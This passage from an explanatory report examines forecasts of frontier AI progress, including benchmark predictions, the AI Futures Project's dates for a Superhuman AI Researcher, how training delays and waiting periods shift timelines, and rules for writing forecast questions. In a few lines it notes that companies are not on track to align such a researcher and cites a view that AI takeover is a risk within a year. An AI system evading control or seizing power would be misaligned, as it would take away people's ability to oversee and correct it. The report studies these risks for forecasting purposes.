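Todd's own forecast was also too slow. In March 2025 he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. His forecast defined the frontier by benchmark scores, and models exceeded his figure by so much that it makes little difference whether internal models are counted.

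However, the size of his error in years depends on how steep the benchmark is. On the S-shaped curve behind ECI, going from 32% to 94% takes a gain in ability equal to 3.5 divided by the benchmark's slope. With the slope of ARC-AGI (0.21), that would be 17 points, or about 14 months of progress at the recent trend. With the slope of WeirdML (0.08), it would be 44 points, or about three years. A forecaster who is a year out can miss the score on a steep benchmark by a wide margin, so it is better to forecast when models will pass a given score than what they will score on a given date.

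The main milestone in the AI Futures Project's November update, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), is further from any benchmark. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the update's authors now expect SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

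These forecasts are about raw capability inside a company. They could come true without anyone releasing a SAR. They could also come true without effective control, since the authors warn that companies are not on track to align a SAR. Someone waiting for a trustworthy AI researcher that a university could use should expect a later date. The milestone is also hard to observe, because no company is likely to face the choice in the definition. Somebody would have to judge what the company would have chosen.

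Changes in the group's forecasts are easy to misread for a similar reason. In spring 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers. By November the headline date was 2027, but that date was for a SAR, which has to automate the rest of AI research as well as the coding. The forecast therefore shifted by more than the roughly one year between the two dates.

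Changing the evidence behind a forecast can also change which account of the frontier it uses. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that they had used METR's time horizons to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive, although nobody knows what horizon it would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two alternative measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up those companies' engineers. Revenue depends on what companies sell, so it follows the release account, whereas the speed-up can come from internal models that no customer has used.

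In November, several methods gave different dates for the same milestone:

| Method | Projected date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |
| Recent progress in choosing good experiments, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extra research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
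| Speed-up of work as reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

Even with one definition, the forecast dates differ by well over a year. The earliest date deserves some caution because it comes from a model that had just failed a test. In August, even the most aggressive version of that model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. Lifland and colleagues now infer that factor from METR's report. They think the acceleration is real and the model was too conservative, but METR's range is wide enough that the true factor could be lower.

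*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many other responses to the METR report. The AI researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within 6–12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. These views don't necessarily conflict, because Christiano is describing a risk and Patel is predicting when AI will reach a level of ability.

### What a training delay changes

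A delay to one company's schedule can delay the frontier by much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this figure slightly understates the effect.

The estimate is small mainly because Anthropic is delaying a training run, not its research. Staff can keep testing ideas on smaller models, so when the run starts in January it can use better methods than it would have in November. The delay also happens only once. A waiting period before each new model is allowed to work on AI research has a larger effect because it applies to every model. The table combines Lifland's estimates with those in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which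 used the same group's model.

| Waiting period | Delay to a SAR | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The same policy has a larger effect on more distant milestones, so how much a 14-day wait slows AI down also depends on the milestone chosen. These figures assume the wait continues throughout the period, which Anthropic has not promised.

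Competition can shrink the effect of a delay further. The frontier reaches an ability when the first developer does, so if only the leader slows down:

delay to the frontier = the leader's delay or its lead over the next developer, whichever is smaller

Suppose the leader would reach some ability on 1 June and its closest rival on 10 June. If a six-week setback delayed the leader to 13 July, the rival would get there first, so the frontier would move by only nine days. If the rival had the setback instead, the frontier wouldn't move. The frontier would move by the full six weeks only if both companies were set back, or if the leader was at least six weeks ahead.

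The formula treats the rival's date as fixed. If the rival depends on copying the leader's methods, its date moves later too, but if it sees a chance to take first place and spends more, its date may move earlier.

### Rules for writing the question

A good question about the frontier should let two people with the same evidence agree on the answer. These rules would prevent most of the confusion described above.

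1. Choose the account first, and say whether internal models and models with restricted access count. Replace "frontier AI" with a phrase such as "any model that an ordinary customer can pay to use".
2. State the tasks, the success rate, the harness, the number of attempts and the budget.
3. If the question uses an index, name its version, and say what happens if the tester changes or discontinues it. Require a margin as well, for example that the lower end of the model's 90% interval is above the threshold.
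4. Separate the date of an event from the date when people learn of it. A question about internal models should stay open for perhaps a year after its deadline, so that companies and outside evaluators have time to report what existed.
5. Name the person or body that decides, and say in advance whether the question resolves "no" or is void if nobody runs the test.
6. For a question about control, write the oversight conditions into the question, and make sure that somebody will pay for enough trials (about 600 clean ones for a limit of 0.5%).
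7. Say how a deliberate slowdown affects the question. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial one, and a forecaster who doesn't define "substantial" can explain away almost any miss.
8. For a gap between developers, give the measure, the date on which the count ends, and whether it starts when a company first had a model or when it released one.

By these rules, the question about software projects could become "By 31 December 2027, will a model that any paying customer can use complete at least 25 of these 50 projects, with one attempt at each, in the named tester's standard harness and for under $1,000 per project?" This wording is clumsier than the original and covers only the release account. Someone who also cares about danger or control would need to ask the internal and oversight versions too. The differences between the three probabilities would show how long forecasters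 expect companies to hold such a model back and how long they expect people to take to bring it under control.
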